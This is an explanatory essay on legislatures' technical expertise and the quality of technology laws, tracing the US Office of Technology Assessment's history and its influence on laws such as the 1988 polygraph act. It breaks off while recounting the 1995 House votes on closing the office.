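# Legislative technical capacity and the quality of technology regulation

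## What is legislative technical capacity, and what would count as a better law?

Legislative technical capacity is the scientific and engineering knowledge of a legislature's staff, together with the time they have to use it. Legislatures make rules for drinking water, medical devices, data networks and artificial intelligence, but few of their members have worked in these fields, so many legislatures have hired help. Wisconsin set up a nonpartisan reference bureau for its lawmakers in 1901, and the US Congress followed with a research service in 1914 and its own drafting lawyers a few years later. In 1972 Congress authorised an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study new technologies and the policy options they raised, but it closed the office in 1995. *The Congressional Bureaucracy* (Cross and Gluck, 2020), a study of Congress's nonpartisan offices, argues that Congress built such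 bodies to protect its own power from an executive branch that knew more than it did.

Supporters of in-house expertise also expect it to produce better laws. Testing that claim requires knowing who writes laws and what "better" means.

### Who writes a technology law

Members of Congress and their senior policy aides seldom write the text of bills. Cross and Gluck, who interviewed more than forty congressional staff between 2017 and 2019, report that an aide usually sends a list of policy decisions, often as bullet points, to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, where a lawyer turns it into statutory text. Each chamber has such an office, and it serves both parties. The House office's web page, *Welcome to the Office of the Legislative Counsel*, gives the aim as "clear, concise, and legally effective" language that carries out members' preferences. The drafters are all lawyers, and the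 job does not require them to know how a neural network or a heart valve works, so the office can produce a definition that is legally sound but technically wrong.

The drafters are also busy. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, told House appropriators that his office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments during the 118th Congress (2023–2024). The office had 68 attorneys in 2024, so the bills alone come to nearly 450 per attorney. By April 2025 it had 73 attorneys and had opened a "formatting only" track, in which it formats a client's text without legal review. A bill from an outside group can be introduced this way without any House lawyer considering whether it works.

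The bullet points come from two kinds of aide. Personal staff work for one member and cover many subjects. *Reading the TA leaves* (Patarino, Apter and colleagues, 2026) reports that they stay for an average of only three years. Committee staff specialise more and tend to stay longer. The Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress*, which drew on more than 140 former members, staff, scientists, lobbyists and others, found that most people in Congress treat committee staff as the experts to ask first. Both kinds of aide can draw on the support agencies, nonpartisan bodies inside the legislative branch that serve all members. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) compiles what others know about a topic and what Congress has done about it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes and also studies technologies. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what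 a bill would cost.

All of these people work inside the legislature, but executive agencies and lobbyists also do a good deal of the writing. Walker (2016), in *Legislating in the Shadows*, used interviews and surveys at some twenty federal agencies and found that agencies give confidential drafting help on the vast majority of bills that directly affect them. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), this help ranges from a conversation to marked-up text. But Patarino and colleagues heard estimates that an ordinary reply takes three weeks to three months. Staff also told the Belfer Center that they hesitate to ask at all when the other party holds the White House, because a draft bill reveals their strategy.

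Lobbyists send lawmakers material without being asked, and one former aide told the Belfer Center that about 90 percent of what an office receives is unsolicited. Some of it consists of model bills, which are ready-made legislative text that outside groups offer to lawmakers. In an earlier survey quoted by Walker, congressional staff said that first drafts typically come from the White House and agencies, or from policy experts and outside groups such as lobbyists. This seems to contradict the picture of lawyers working from bullet points, unless the lawyers often rework text that began elsewhere.

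Fellows are a borderline case. They are scientists and engineers paid by an outside body, such as TechCongress, to work in a congressional office for about a year. They do the work of staff, but Congress does not employ them, and they usually take their knowledge with them when they leave.

In a parliamentary system, the executive drafts most bills, so parliament's own experts work less on the first version of a law than on questioning and amending what a ministry has written. An adviser there can have a lot of influence even if little of it is visible in the text of the law.

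### Where expertise can change a bill

Technical expertise can first help before a bill exists. Most of Congress's work is reactive, more than 80 percent by one former aide's estimate. For example, Congress passed the Project BioShield Act to pay for vaccines and other countermeasures after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. Someone who follows biology closely might warn a committee about a comparable danger before anyone dies. One possible danger comes from machines that print DNA to order, which can help make a malaria drug or, potentially, a virus.

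A law's definitions determine whom it covers. If a statute defines "automated decision systems" as any software that ranks records, it covers ordinary spreadsheets. If it names one current technique, companies can avoid the law by switching to another. A lawyer can write either definition clearly, but it takes someone who knows the technology to see that it is too broad or too narrow.

An expert can also say that a requirement will not work. Sometimes no product can meet it, but more often the problem is that the agency that must carry it out may not have enough money, staff or legal authority. Patarino and colleagues point out that vague wording and a low cost help a bill win votes but make it harder to implement. Staff who warn of this are asking their member to make the bill harder to pass so that it will work better later, and the member may reasonably refuse.

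Technical expertise also helps legislative staff check lobbyists' claims. J.C. Cannon, a former Microsoft programme manager, spent 2016 as a TechCongress fellow with the House Ways and Means Committee. He worked on a proposal to give medical devices identification numbers, so that patients with a faulty heart valve could be traced and warned. An industry representative complained that this would be hard. Cannon asked which data formats and interfaces the companies used, and said the job sounded like a day's work. By his account, the lobbyist soon left. The Belfer Center retells the story as an example of expertise at work, and it illustrates well how technical knowledge can be used to test a lobbyist's claim. But the story is Cannon's own version, and it doesn't cover whether the exchange affected the law.

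Last, somebody must decide which decisions to delegate to an agency or other body. Congress leaves most technical numbers to others. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group that argues Congress can and should give agencies detailed instructions, concedes that a statute would almost never cap lead in drinking water at 15 micrograms per litre. There are good reasons to delegate such numbers, since measurements improve and statutes are slow to change. But a legislature without technical staff may delegate for the worse reason that nobody there could have chosen the number. Expertise should help lawmakers tell the two situations apart and write delegations properly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* (2026) offers a template clause that names the subject of the rules, lists what they must contain, and sets a deadline and an expiry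 date.

### Absorptive capacity

A legislature's absorptive capacity is the ability of lawmakers and their staff to recognise, understand and apply outside knowledge. They may lack this ability even when they have access to experts. The term comes from business research. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued that a firm's ability to evaluate and use outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows about the subject. They cited earlier findings that firms with their own research laboratories make better use of outside research.

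Tudor and Warner (2019), in *The Congressional Futures Office*, believe that Congress has plenty of expertise to draw on. The United States has more than 1,800 think tanks, and spending on lobbying rose sixfold in real terms between 1983 and 2013. In their view, Congress lacks people with the time and background to sort through all this, and committee procedures that put the results to use. Thomas (2019), in *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, reports similar evidence from the National Academy of Public Administration, which asked members and staff, at Congress's request, what technical help they wanted. They wanted detailed reports, but also answers within hours or days, an expert to talk a problem over with, and introductions to leading authorities.

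A 200-page assessment makes more knowledge available, but an office with nobody to read it gains nothing, whereas an engineer on a committee's staff adds to both technical and absorptive capacity. The analogy with firms is limited, though, because a company that misjudges a technology loses money, while a lawmaker who ignores sound advice may lose nothing and may even win votes by it. Tudor and Warner partly allow for this by listing partisan, short-term priorities among the things that hold Congress back, along with thin resources and bypassed committees. But they were also arguing for a new office of their own design, and more staff is more likely to help lawmakers who lack technical knowledge than those who don't care about it.

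### Four levels of quality

A law can be technically sound whether or not one agrees with its aims. Suppose a legislature bans the sale of petrol cars from a given year. If the act defines engine types correctly, gives manufacturers enough time, and names an agency able to enforce it, a driver who opposes the ban should still be able to admit that it would do what its sponsors intend. Technical staff can fairly be held responsible for this kind of soundness.

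In practice, technical advice and policy preference are hard to separate. Patarino and colleagues warn that agency staff who dislike a bill's goal may give technical feedback that happens to support their view. When someone calls a bill "unworkable," a legislature needs some knowledge of its own to tell whether the problem is technical or the critic is trying to stop the bill.

A law's soundness can show in what lawmakers hear, in its text, in how much it leaves to agencies, and in how it performs. Researchers have found something to measure at each of these levels, but every measure has a flaw.

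**Level 1, what lawmakers hear.** *Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, assembles records of 731,810 witnesses at 74,077 congressional hearings from 1961 to 2018 and estimates how much "analytical information" each testimony contained, meaning falsifiable statements about the policy under discussion. Agency officials and think tank researchers scored highest, while private citizens and religious groups scored lower. But committees choose their witnesses, partly for partisan ends. They call more analytical witnesses while they are still exploring a subject, and fewer once a particular bill is before them. The score also doesn't measure whether the statements are true, since a lobbyist's wrong figure counts as much as a right one, or whether members listened to them.

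**Level 2, what the text says.** In *Quality of legislation and compliance*, Osnabrügge and Vannoni (2024) scored the vagueness of 21 European Union directives, which are laws that set goals for member states to write into their own legislation. The score is the percentage of vague words in a text ("may", "perhaps") minus the percentage of concrete ones ("must", "never"). They compared the scores with law students' judgements, in 299 cases, of whether a country had put a directive's goals into national law fully and on time. The probability of compliance was 11 percentage points lower for a fairly vague directive (80th percentile) than for a fairly clear one (20th percentile). The result held after they allowed for the length of the text, the countries' preferences and their administrative resources. It is useful, but it comes from a small set of laws, and the word list is crude for legal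 purposes because "may" in a statute often clearly grants a power. The score also can't detect mistakes about the technology that are written in concrete words, which only a reader who knows the subject will notice.

Length is an even worse guide. *Leximetrics* (2002), a paper that used word counts to compare laws across countries, assumed that longer laws are generally more specific, but gave a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit as an obvious exception. A long statute may be precise or just cluttered. Length also complicated Osnabrügge and Vannoni's measure of complexity, which counted the words that modify nouns. Complex directives seemed at first to have worse compliance, but the effect disappeared once they took length into account.

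**Level 3 is how much the law leaves to agencies.** Scholars used to judge this by reading statutes themselves. *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* (Vannoni, Ash and Morelli, 2020) instead used software that parses the grammar of each sentence to find who must or may do what. It found that US state legislatures wrote more detailed laws after reforms made agencies more independent, presumably because they trusted those agencies less to follow their wishes. So a detailed law may reflect distrust of agencies rather than knowledge of the subject, and no amount of delegation is right for every law.

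The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright* has complicated the measure. For decades, American judges had deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so a gap in the text in effect gave the agency power. The case concerned whether a 1976 fisheries law allowed an agency to make boats pay for the federal observers they carried, and the ruling means that judges now decide for themselves what ambiguous words mean. *The Nondelegation Doctrine After Loper Bright* (Keane, 2026) explains that Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term, although a statute may be ambiguous about that too. A count that treats every vague phrase as agency discretion will therefore overstate agencies' power, because courts now interpret some of those phrases. Two years after the ruling, the Foundation for American Innovation could find no chamber, committee or drafting office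 that had changed how it writes delegations.

**Level 4 is how the law performs.** This level matters most and is the hardest to trace back to the drafting. Indicators include compliance and disagreement between courts. *The Economic Costs of Ambiguous Laws* (Giommoni, Guiso and colleagues, 2025) found that Italy's highest court was more likely to disagree with lower courts when a case involved a poorly written law, and estimated that clearer drafting would have raised Italian GDP by 5 percent. But court disputes reveal ambiguity, and even a clear law can fail. Enforcement budgets and the economy also affect results.

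Frequent amendment may mean that a statute was badly drafted, or that lawmakers are keeping it up to date, which is desirable for a fast-moving technology. Telling the two apart requires looking at what each amendment does, since an amendment that repairs a faulty definition counts against the original drafters, while one that responds to a new product does not. The quantity of law is also hard to interpret. Marginal Revolution's *Do more laws boost economic growth?* (2025), a blog post, reproduces the abstract of a study of US states from 1965 to 2012 in which additional legislation raised growth. The effect came from contingent clauses, which spell out what happens if some condition arises. Those clauses make a statute longer, but in this case the added length seems to have been useful.

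### Why cause is hard to establish

If legislatures with many technical staff write clearer laws, the staff may not be the reason. Legislatures that pay for expertise also tend to differ from others in wealth, workload and politics, and any of these could improve the drafting on its own. Richer states can also afford better agencies, which make their laws work better regardless of how clear the text is.

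A second bias, in the opposite direction, makes expert help look less effective than it is, because legislatures call in experts for the hardest subjects. Suppose two states pass 100 technology laws each. State A has a technical unit and passes 80 hard laws and 20 easy ones. State B has no unit and passes 20 hard laws and 80 easy ones. With the unit's help, 30 percent of hard laws and 5 percent of easy ones need correcting within three years; without it, the rates are 40 and 10 percent. State A then has to correct 24 hard laws and one easy one, or 25 in all, while State B corrects eight of each, or 16. The totals suggest that experts make laws worse, although the unit lowered the correction rate for both kinds. Comparing laws of similar difficulty would remove the bias in this example, but real statutes are not labeled by difficulty.

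Researchers look instead for sudden changes that had little to do with the quality of the laws. Giommoni and colleagues used a reform that reassigned Italian firms to different courts, some of which produced more legal uncertainty than others. This helps separate the effect of unclear law from other differences between firms. It shows the harm that bad drafting does, but not whether technical staff would have prevented it.

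The closure of the OTA makes it possible to study the effect of staff more directly. Ban and colleagues compared committees that had relied heavily on information from inside Congress with those that had relied on it less, before and after 1995. If both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any gap that opened between them is the effect of losing the office. That assumption is hard to meet here because the new Republican majority that closed the office was also cutting other congressional staff and had its own ideas about which witnesses to call.

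## How did the Office of Technology Assessment work, and did its reports change laws?

To learn how OTA worked and whether a particular report changed a particular law, one has to follow individual reports from the committee that requested them to the statute that Congress passed, sometimes years later. Comparing committees before and after OTA closed in 1995 may show that something changed, but it can't answer either question.

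### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the 1960s Congress was paying for rockets, reactors and missiles that few of its members could judge. Many of the experts who testified about these programmes worked for the agencies that ran them. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often relied on "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money if Congress approved it. Kunkle (1995) argues that Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) mainly to get technical advice from outside the executive branch. Kunkle's history of the office, *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, was written as Republican leaders were planning to abolish it.

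Two disputes around 1970 made the problem more obvious. The Nixon administration wanted a supersonic passenger aircraft and a system for shooting down ballistic missiles. Some of the president's science advisers told Congress they opposed these projects, and in January 1973 Nixon abolished their committee.

Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on science, wanted something more ambitious: a body that would warn Congress about the side effects of new technologies, especially pollution, before they became serious. Opponents called this "technology arrestment." The economist Larry Ruff told the subcommittee that nobody could work out all the effects of a technology, even in hindsight, and that Congress would do better to charge polluters a fee. Daddario and his allies replied that the office would only supply information, not regulate, and they talked more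 and more about the imbalance between Congress and the president.

Members also worried about who would control the office. The original bill let the president appoint four members of its governing board. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, estimated that these appointees and other officials under the president's influence would give him control of seven of the eleven votes. Brooks persuaded the House to give the four seats to members of Congress instead. The House then passed the bill 256 to 118, with most Democrats in favour and Republicans almost evenly split. The final act, which Nixon signed in October 1972, set up a Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party. The director sat on the board without a vote.

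### From a request to a report

An assessment usually began with informal talks between OTA and a committee's staff. A committee chair could then make a formal request, either alone or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. OTA's board and director could also start studies, but an ordinary member of Congress could not. According to OTA's *The Assessment Process*, most requests came from the chair and the senior minority member together.

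OTA's staff checked whether they had the people to do the work, whether they could say anything useful, and whether members of both parties were interested. The director then sent a proposal to the board, which decided whether to go ahead.

Once the board had approved a study, the project team put together an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the subject. A panel on power lines, for example, might have included utility managers and environmental campaigners. Each panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA did not ask panel members to agree, whereas the National Academies generally try to get their experts to reach a shared recommendation. OTA's staff were responsible for the conclusions, so an industry representative could argue against a finding but could not veto it.

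The team did most of the research and writing itself. According to OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the team also hired contractors for particular analyses, ran workshops and surveys, visited sites, and briefed the committee along the way. Executive agencies sometimes withheld cost and performance data that the team needed. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, says in the Statecraft interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that the office could then turn to its board. Many board members chaired powerful committees that could demand the data. OTA also had its own subpoena power but never used it.

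Colleagues and outside experts reviewed the draft. After revisions and the director's approval, the board had to authorise its release. The committee received the full report, every member of Congress received a summary, and the Government Printing Office published it. OTA said the whole process took one to two years. *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review of 18 reports by five staff members, put the average at 24 months, the length of a Congress.

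A typical report analysed a problem and then set out options for dealing with it. Blair says that OTA made recommendations in its first assessment, decided this was a mistake, and never did so again. But the internal review found explicit or implicit recommendations in seven of the 18 reports. It found no prohibition on them in the 1972 act and no written policy against them. Avoiding recommendations was therefore a custom that some project teams ignored. Most of the congressional staff the reviewers interviewed thought recommendations were dangerous for the office, although many would accept one if the evidence overwhelmingly favoured a single option.

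The options were often the weakest part of the reports. About eight of the 18 said little or nothing about what each option would cost, how well it would work or what else it might cause. When the reviewers asked project directors how they had developed their options, the most common answers were staff brainstorming and the director "sitting and thinking." This was a serious weakness in an office that served lawmakers, because a committee might read 200 careful pages about a problem and still have no good way to choose between two clauses that might fix it. The sample was small, and OTA's own programme managers picked the reports. They had little reason to choose their worst work, so the office's average report may have been weaker.

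OTA never grew large. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* gives its budget as $2 million in 1974 and $21.3 million in 1995. In 2019 prices, the budget rose from $8.6 million to $33.4 million over that period, with a peak of $35.1 million in 1992. Congress capped the permanent staff at 143 from 1985, but temporary staff, and probably contractors, brought the reported total to about 200 in the early 1990s. More than half of the research staff had doctorates, and about 40 percent were temporary staff recruited for particular studies. Nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in panels and workshops.

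Once it was well established, the Office of Technology Assessment had 30 to 60 projects under way at a time and started about 20 new ones a year. Its 1995 budget works out to roughly a million dollars per new project. Over its lifetime the office produced about 750 publications, counting background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

### The troubled 1970s

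OTA's board set a bad precedent by going ahead with the office's first study without waiting for its advisory council, a group of outside experts who were supposed to comment on proposed studies. Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chairman, wanted OTA to examine generic drugs because manufacturers and government experts had given his health subcommittee contradictory testimony. The council was not due to meet for another month. It continued to lose influence, and its chairman, Harold Brown, then president of the California Institute of Technology, resigned in 1975.

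Critics came to see OTA as Kennedy's office. The journalist Donald Lambro claimed in a 1980 book that its studies concentrated on the senator's interests and agreed with his views. Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee that oversaw its funding, told OTA in 1979 that colleagues kept complaining to him that its studies were mediocre and mostly lay in a warehouse "gathering dust." Members also complained that contracts ran late or over budget. OTA blamed the overruns mainly on changes in scope after work had begun.

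The reports were hard to use. OTA's founders had expected a small staff to coordinate studies by contractors, and according to Blair, the contractors wrote for other specialists. Congress had gained a source of technical advice but could not benefit much from it, because its aides could not easily absorb the results and the reports generally did not address the choices it faced.

Daddario, OTA's first director, resigned in 1977. His successor, Russell Peterson, an environmentalist and former governor of Delaware, tried to revive the idea of early warning and drew up a list of priority subjects for OTA to study. But staff who worked on Peterson's priorities could not also work on the committees' requests. Several of the people making those requests sat on his board, and he left after about a year.

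John Gibbons, a physicist from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, directed OTA from 1979 to 1993. He ended the cost overruns and began asking committees every year what they needed. OTA's staff gradually took over the writing from contractors, and the office worked hard on its summaries. It called the one-page versions "Senator-sized." Blair thinks OTA's influence grew as its reports became easier to read.

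Kunkle agrees that Gibbons made OTA stable and respected, but thinks it became a service that answered questions and gave up most of Daddario's plan for it to raise questions itself. That loss matters for the quality of law, because a committee that knows little about a technology may not know what to ask. But Blair recalls that Gibbons still used the advisory council to help OTA prepare for subjects that were likely to come up, while the committees kept control of what OTA studied.

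### Did serving both parties make OTA neutral?

Bruce Bimber's book on OTA, *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, argues that whether experts who work close to politicians take sides depends on the institution they work for. An adviser to a president serves one person and gains by being loyal, but OTA served many committees, both chambers and both parties. If it took one side in a dispute, it would please some of them and anger others who had a say in its budget. On this theory, neutrality was the safest strategy for OTA, whatever its staff privately thought.

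The history fits the theory quite well. Nixon's displeasure alone was enough for him to abolish his science advisory committee. Peterson lost the support of committee chairs when he tried to set his own agenda, and Gibbons won it back by staying out of disputes. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) likewise says OTA kept the favour of both parties through the 1980s because it refused to endorse legislative proposals.

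OTA's board was evenly split between the parties, but the right to request studies belonged to committee chairs, who come from the majority party. Democrats controlled the House from OTA's founding until 1995, so the office could have treated each question fairly and still spent most of its time on questions that Democrats had chosen.

The internal review partly supports this worry. The reviewers heard no complaint that OTA consistently favoured one party's positions, but they found lapses of objectivity in seven of the 18 reports and judged one so one-sided that readers could fairly call it advocacy. Only a few of the reports included any option for reducing the federal government's role. The reviewers thought this partly reasonable, since OTA wrote for a federal legislature, but warned that readers could take it for ideological bias. Bimber's theory can explain why OTA avoided open partisanship,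 but it does less to explain assumptions that the staff and their reviewers shared and therefore did not notice.

### Lie detectors: from report to statute

The polygraph, or lie detector, is a good case for judging OTA's influence because one can compare what the office found with what Congress enacted. The machine records breathing, sweating, and changes in the heart and blood vessels while an examiner asks questions. In February 1983 the House Committee on Government Operations asked OTA whether the polygraph worked. The committee's chairman, Jack Brooks, had insisted on congressional control of OTA eleven years earlier. The Reagan administration was moving to test far more federal employees, both to investigate leaks and to screen people with access to secrets.

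OTA published *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* in November 1983, nine months after the request. It was this fast partly because the report was a "technical memorandum" on one scientific question, without the broad policy study that a full assessment required. The staff collected existing research and discarded studies that fell below minimum scientific standards. For investigations of specific crimes, this left ten studies of real cases and fourteen simulations.

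The report's *Conclusions* chapter separates two uses of polygraph tests that earlier reviews had lumped together. In criminal investigations, where the police already have a few suspects and know a good deal about the crime, the tests did better than chance. In the ten studies of real cases, they correctly identified 86.3 percent of guilty people on average, but wrongly classed 19.1 percent of innocent people as deceptive. For screening job applicants or employees, OTA found almost no relevant research and concluded that the tests were unproven. The CIA claimed that its classified research supported the tests, but OTA did not review that research.

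OTA also explained why screening would produce many false accusations even if the test were very accurate. Suppose an agency tests 1,000 people, 50 of whom are guilty, and the test is right 95 percent of the time. It will catch about 47 of the guilty but also fail about 47 of the 950 innocent people, so half of those who fail have done nothing wrong. If only one person in 1,000 is guilty, about 50 innocent people will fail along with the culprit.

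Five years later, Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which follows some of these findings closely and departs from others.

| What OTA found in 1983 | What the 1988 act says |
|---|---|
| No good evidence supports polygraph screening | Most private employers may not screen applicants or staff, but security firms and companies handling controlled drugs may test some applicants |
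| Tests do better than chance in investigations of specific crimes | An employer investigating a theft or similar loss may request a test from an employee who had access to the property and whom it reasonably suspects |
| Innocent people fail fairly often | In such an investigation, an employer needs additional evidence before it can act against someone over a test result |
| The evidence does not support screening federal employees for security | Federal, state and local governments are exempt |

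The strongest sign of OTA's influence is the law's distinction between screening and investigation. In the previous Congress, the House had passed a ban with exemptions for five industries, and a Senate committee had approved a total ban on testing by private employers. The Senate bill of December 1987 differed from both by basing its main distinction on what the research supported. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), the committee's report on the bill, quotes OTA's finding on screening at length and explains that the bill bans tests for which there is no evidence of validity and regulates those for which there is some. The distinction also shaped the definitions. The act bans "lie detectors" of every kind, including voice stress analysers, but allows only the polygraph in investigations, because the committee had seen no evidence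 for the other devices.

The committee misreported one of OTA's examples. It wrote that a test with 95 percent accuracy would label 47 innocent people guilty in every 1,000 examined, but left out OTA's assumption that 50 of the 1,000 were guilty. It also applied the figure to the technique that police use in criminal investigations, whereas OTA had been discussing screening. The errors did no obvious harm to the bill, but they show that a committee can get a report's main point right without fully following the argument.

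Some of the act's technical detail came from elsewhere. The committee says it took many provisions from Defense Department rules, which strictly limited who could give a test and what they could ask. The requirement that a test last at least 90 minutes probably came from testimony to the committee by F. Lee Bailey, a prominent defender of the polygraph, who said that the 15-minute examinations common in workplaces were not really polygraph tests.

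The demand for a law came from outside OTA. Congress had been looking into workplace polygraphs since the mid-1960s, and members had introduced almost 50 bills on them since 1973. By 1988 twelve states and the District of Columbia prohibited most private employers from requiring or requesting the tests, but employers got around these laws by sending applicants to a neighbouring state. Workers described unfair treatment, unions and civil liberties groups wanted a ban, and several business associations that had opposed the House bill accepted the Senate's narrower one. Congress would probably have passed some federal law eventually without OTA, but it seems less likely that the law would have treated screening and investigations so differently.

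Political bargaining best explains where the act departs from the evidence. OTA had found no scientific reason to think that screening worked better for security guards or pharmacy staff than for anyone else, but the House bill exempted two industries and the final act let security and drug companies screen. The exemption for governments is more striking, because Congress had originally asked OTA about federal employees. The Senate committee defended it by arguing that public employees had constitutional protections that private ones lacked. The intelligence agencies were also watching the bill. The CIA's internal memo *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988) notes that, according to congressional staff, any concerns not already met by the agency's exemptions could be dealt with in the final negotiations between the two chambers.

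As a result, the law had its greatest effect on private business. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (J. L. Cross, 1989) credits the law with eliminating 85 percent of the tests then in use. The Senate committee had estimated that the same share of tests were for screening or random checks, so the figure may be a forecast of compliance rather than a count of tests eliminated. Federal screening survived, and almost 25 years after OTA's report, the Congressional Research Service (2007) still listed whether to continue polygraph screening at the Department of Energy among the questions before Congress.

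### E-mail, clean air and electricity

Legislation followed OTA's work on electronic surveillance more quickly. The 1968 federal wiretapping law protected conversations that could be overheard, so it largely didn't cover e-mail and other data. OTA pointed out this gap in an October 1985 report, and a year later the Electronic Communications Privacy Act extended protection to electronic messages in transit and in storage. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited the report in explaining the bill. But the sponsors had introduced the bill in September 1985, before OTA published, and civil liberties groups and e-mail companies already wanted a law. So the report probably helped the sponsors defend and refine a proposal they already had. OTA had also examined video surveillance, which the act barely addressed.

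Reports could also help a committee without leaving such a clear mark on the text of a law. In the late 1980s, when Congress was debating the Clean Air Act, OTA produced an assessment for the responsible House and Senate committees. By Blair's account, staff on both sides then kept asking the OTA team questions, such as how a particular provision would affect a given state. These answers, which do not appear in the original report, may have been more valuable than the report itself. A senator deciding how to vote on a clause needs to know how it would affect their state and has no time to wait for a two-year study.

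Blair also describes a study of the electric power industry. Many utilities warned Congress that the grid might collapse if lawmakers allowed more competition. OTA concluded that competition was technically feasible if Congress introduced it carefully, and the industry later opened up to it. Blair remembers that John Dingell, who chaired the House committee caught in the middle of the dispute, was grateful for the answer. OTA was checking an interested party's technical claim, which is help that a legislature can't easily get from lobbyists. However, Blair ran OTA's energy programme, so he is not a neutral judge of its success, and he does not link the finding to any particular clause in a law.

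### Missile defence

OTA had much less effect on missile defence. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against ballistic missiles that the press soon named "Star Wars." In 1984 OTA published a background paper on it by Ash Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense. Blair says that the question was a narrow one, whether the system would work, and that the evidence was fairly clear that it would not as first envisaged. Two full assessments, also critical, followed in 1985 and 1988.

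The administration accused OTA of revealing military secrets, but Kunkle says the charge did not hold up. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, claimed that at least one OTA division had put discrediting the missile defence programme ahead of balanced analysis. It also reported that experts from the programme and from Los Alamos National Laboratory had questioned the paper's technical accuracy. Gibbons asked three other analysts to review the paper. They praised it and advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence too. Four years later Senator Jesse Helms was still calling OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted."

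The administration continued the programme, and Congress kept funding it. OTA's conclusion did not compel either to stop. A member could accept that a perfect shield was out of reach and still want a partial one, more research, or something to bargain with in talks with the Soviet Union. The programme was also the president's own, and its defenders were far more powerful than those of the polygraph. Few people other than the employers and examiners who used polygraph screening had a reason to defend a test that did not work, and Congress could satisfy some of them with exemptions.

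The episode also fits poorly with Bimber's theory. OTA reached a technical conclusion that suited one party, and many Republicans took it as proof of bias. Even an office that recommends nothing will sometimes help one side by answering a factual question honestly. Kunkle writes that OTA largely avoided contentious subjects after 1984. That may describe much of the office's other work, but it is hard to reconcile with OTA's two later reports on the same programme.

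### How committees used the reports

These are the cases people remember, so they probably make OTA look more influential than it usually was. In The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*, Vary Coates said only that a report "occasionally" had a clear, identifiable impact.

However, Patashnik (2019), in *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis*, sums up the empirical work on Congress, including a 1995 study by the political scientist David Whiteman, as uniformly finding that analytical reports have little independent effect on what lawmakers decide. The polygraph report might well have had little independent effect too, because it worked together with state laws, union pressure and 15 years of earlier bills. Patashnik thinks that critics expect too much of Congress. A report can improve a law without changing anyone's vote if it helps the bill's supporters write a better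 one.

In *Congressional committees as users of analysis*, Weiss (1989) asked committee staff how they used analysis. They knew about a great deal of it and used it mainly for political advantage, to support positions they already held. They also took seriously its warnings of problems and its guidance on particular points. Weiss found little sign that it led them to rethink a problem from the beginning, which was roughly what Daddario had hoped technology assessment would do. Staff valued information more when they knew and trusted its source and understood the source's political motives. This helps explain why OTA guarded its reputation carefully, and why a body inside Congress might persuade people whom an equally expert outsider could not.

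OTA was a trusted source, but it often failed to deliver its reports in time. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained in 2001 that too many came well after Congress had made its decisions. He said a late report might have some intellectual value, but he did not think it helped Congress do its job, according to the Congressional Research Service.

OTA's own reviewers found that a report could come too late for one Congress and still be useful to a later one. In several instances, they wrote, Congress had passed laws that bore many marks of an OTA report about five years after it came out. The polygraph act passed five years after OTA's report on the subject. A long gap makes influence harder to prove, since other people may have reached the same ideas in the meantime, and a report that influences a later law is little help to a chair who needs an answer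 before a vote. Several congressional staff told the reviewers that they would have preferred a more modest study, with options, in time for their legislation.

OTA's reports also had few readers. Blair recalls that staff on the committees that had requested a study "devoured" it, while aides in ordinary members' offices were much less likely to read it. When the reviewers asked former congressional staff to evaluate 12 reports, the staff found a third of them extremely difficult to use because of how OTA had organised them. Most current staff said they usually had time only for the summary. OTA's reputation thus depended on a fairly small group of committee leaders and their aides, and many of those leaders lost their chairmanships when Republicans took control of Congress in 1995.

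## Why was the office closed, and what changed afterwards?

In November 1994 Republicans won control of the House for the first time in 40 years, and they took the Senate as well. They had promised to shrink the government and meant to start with Congress. *On the Edge* (1995), in the American Institute of Physics' science policy newsletter FYI, reported in March that congressional leaders wanted to cut $200 million from a legislative budget of $2.4 billion. OTA cost about $22 million a year. Senator Connie Mack, the Florida Republican whose subcommittee set the Senate's version of this budget, said he intended to end OTA's funding.

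### How Congress closed OTA

The House nearly saved the office. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who had run the glass company Corning, proposed cutting OTA's budget to $15 million, eliminating 50 of its 190 jobs and moving the rest into CRS. On 21 June the House accepted his wording by 228 votes to 201, but then rejected the amendment as a whole by 214 to 213. Democrats accused Republican leaders of ignoring two members who were still trying to vote, according to *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (AIP's FYI, 1995).

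The leaders agreed to hold the vote again the next day, and this time the amendment passed by 220 to 204. Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the bill, had told members that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, strongly opposed it. Packard also warned that the money would come from the Library of Congress, which would have to leave a quarter of its new holdings uncatalogued (Congressional Record, 1995). The Congressional Research Service states in its history of OTA that Houghton's amendment did not pass, but it failed only in the first vote.

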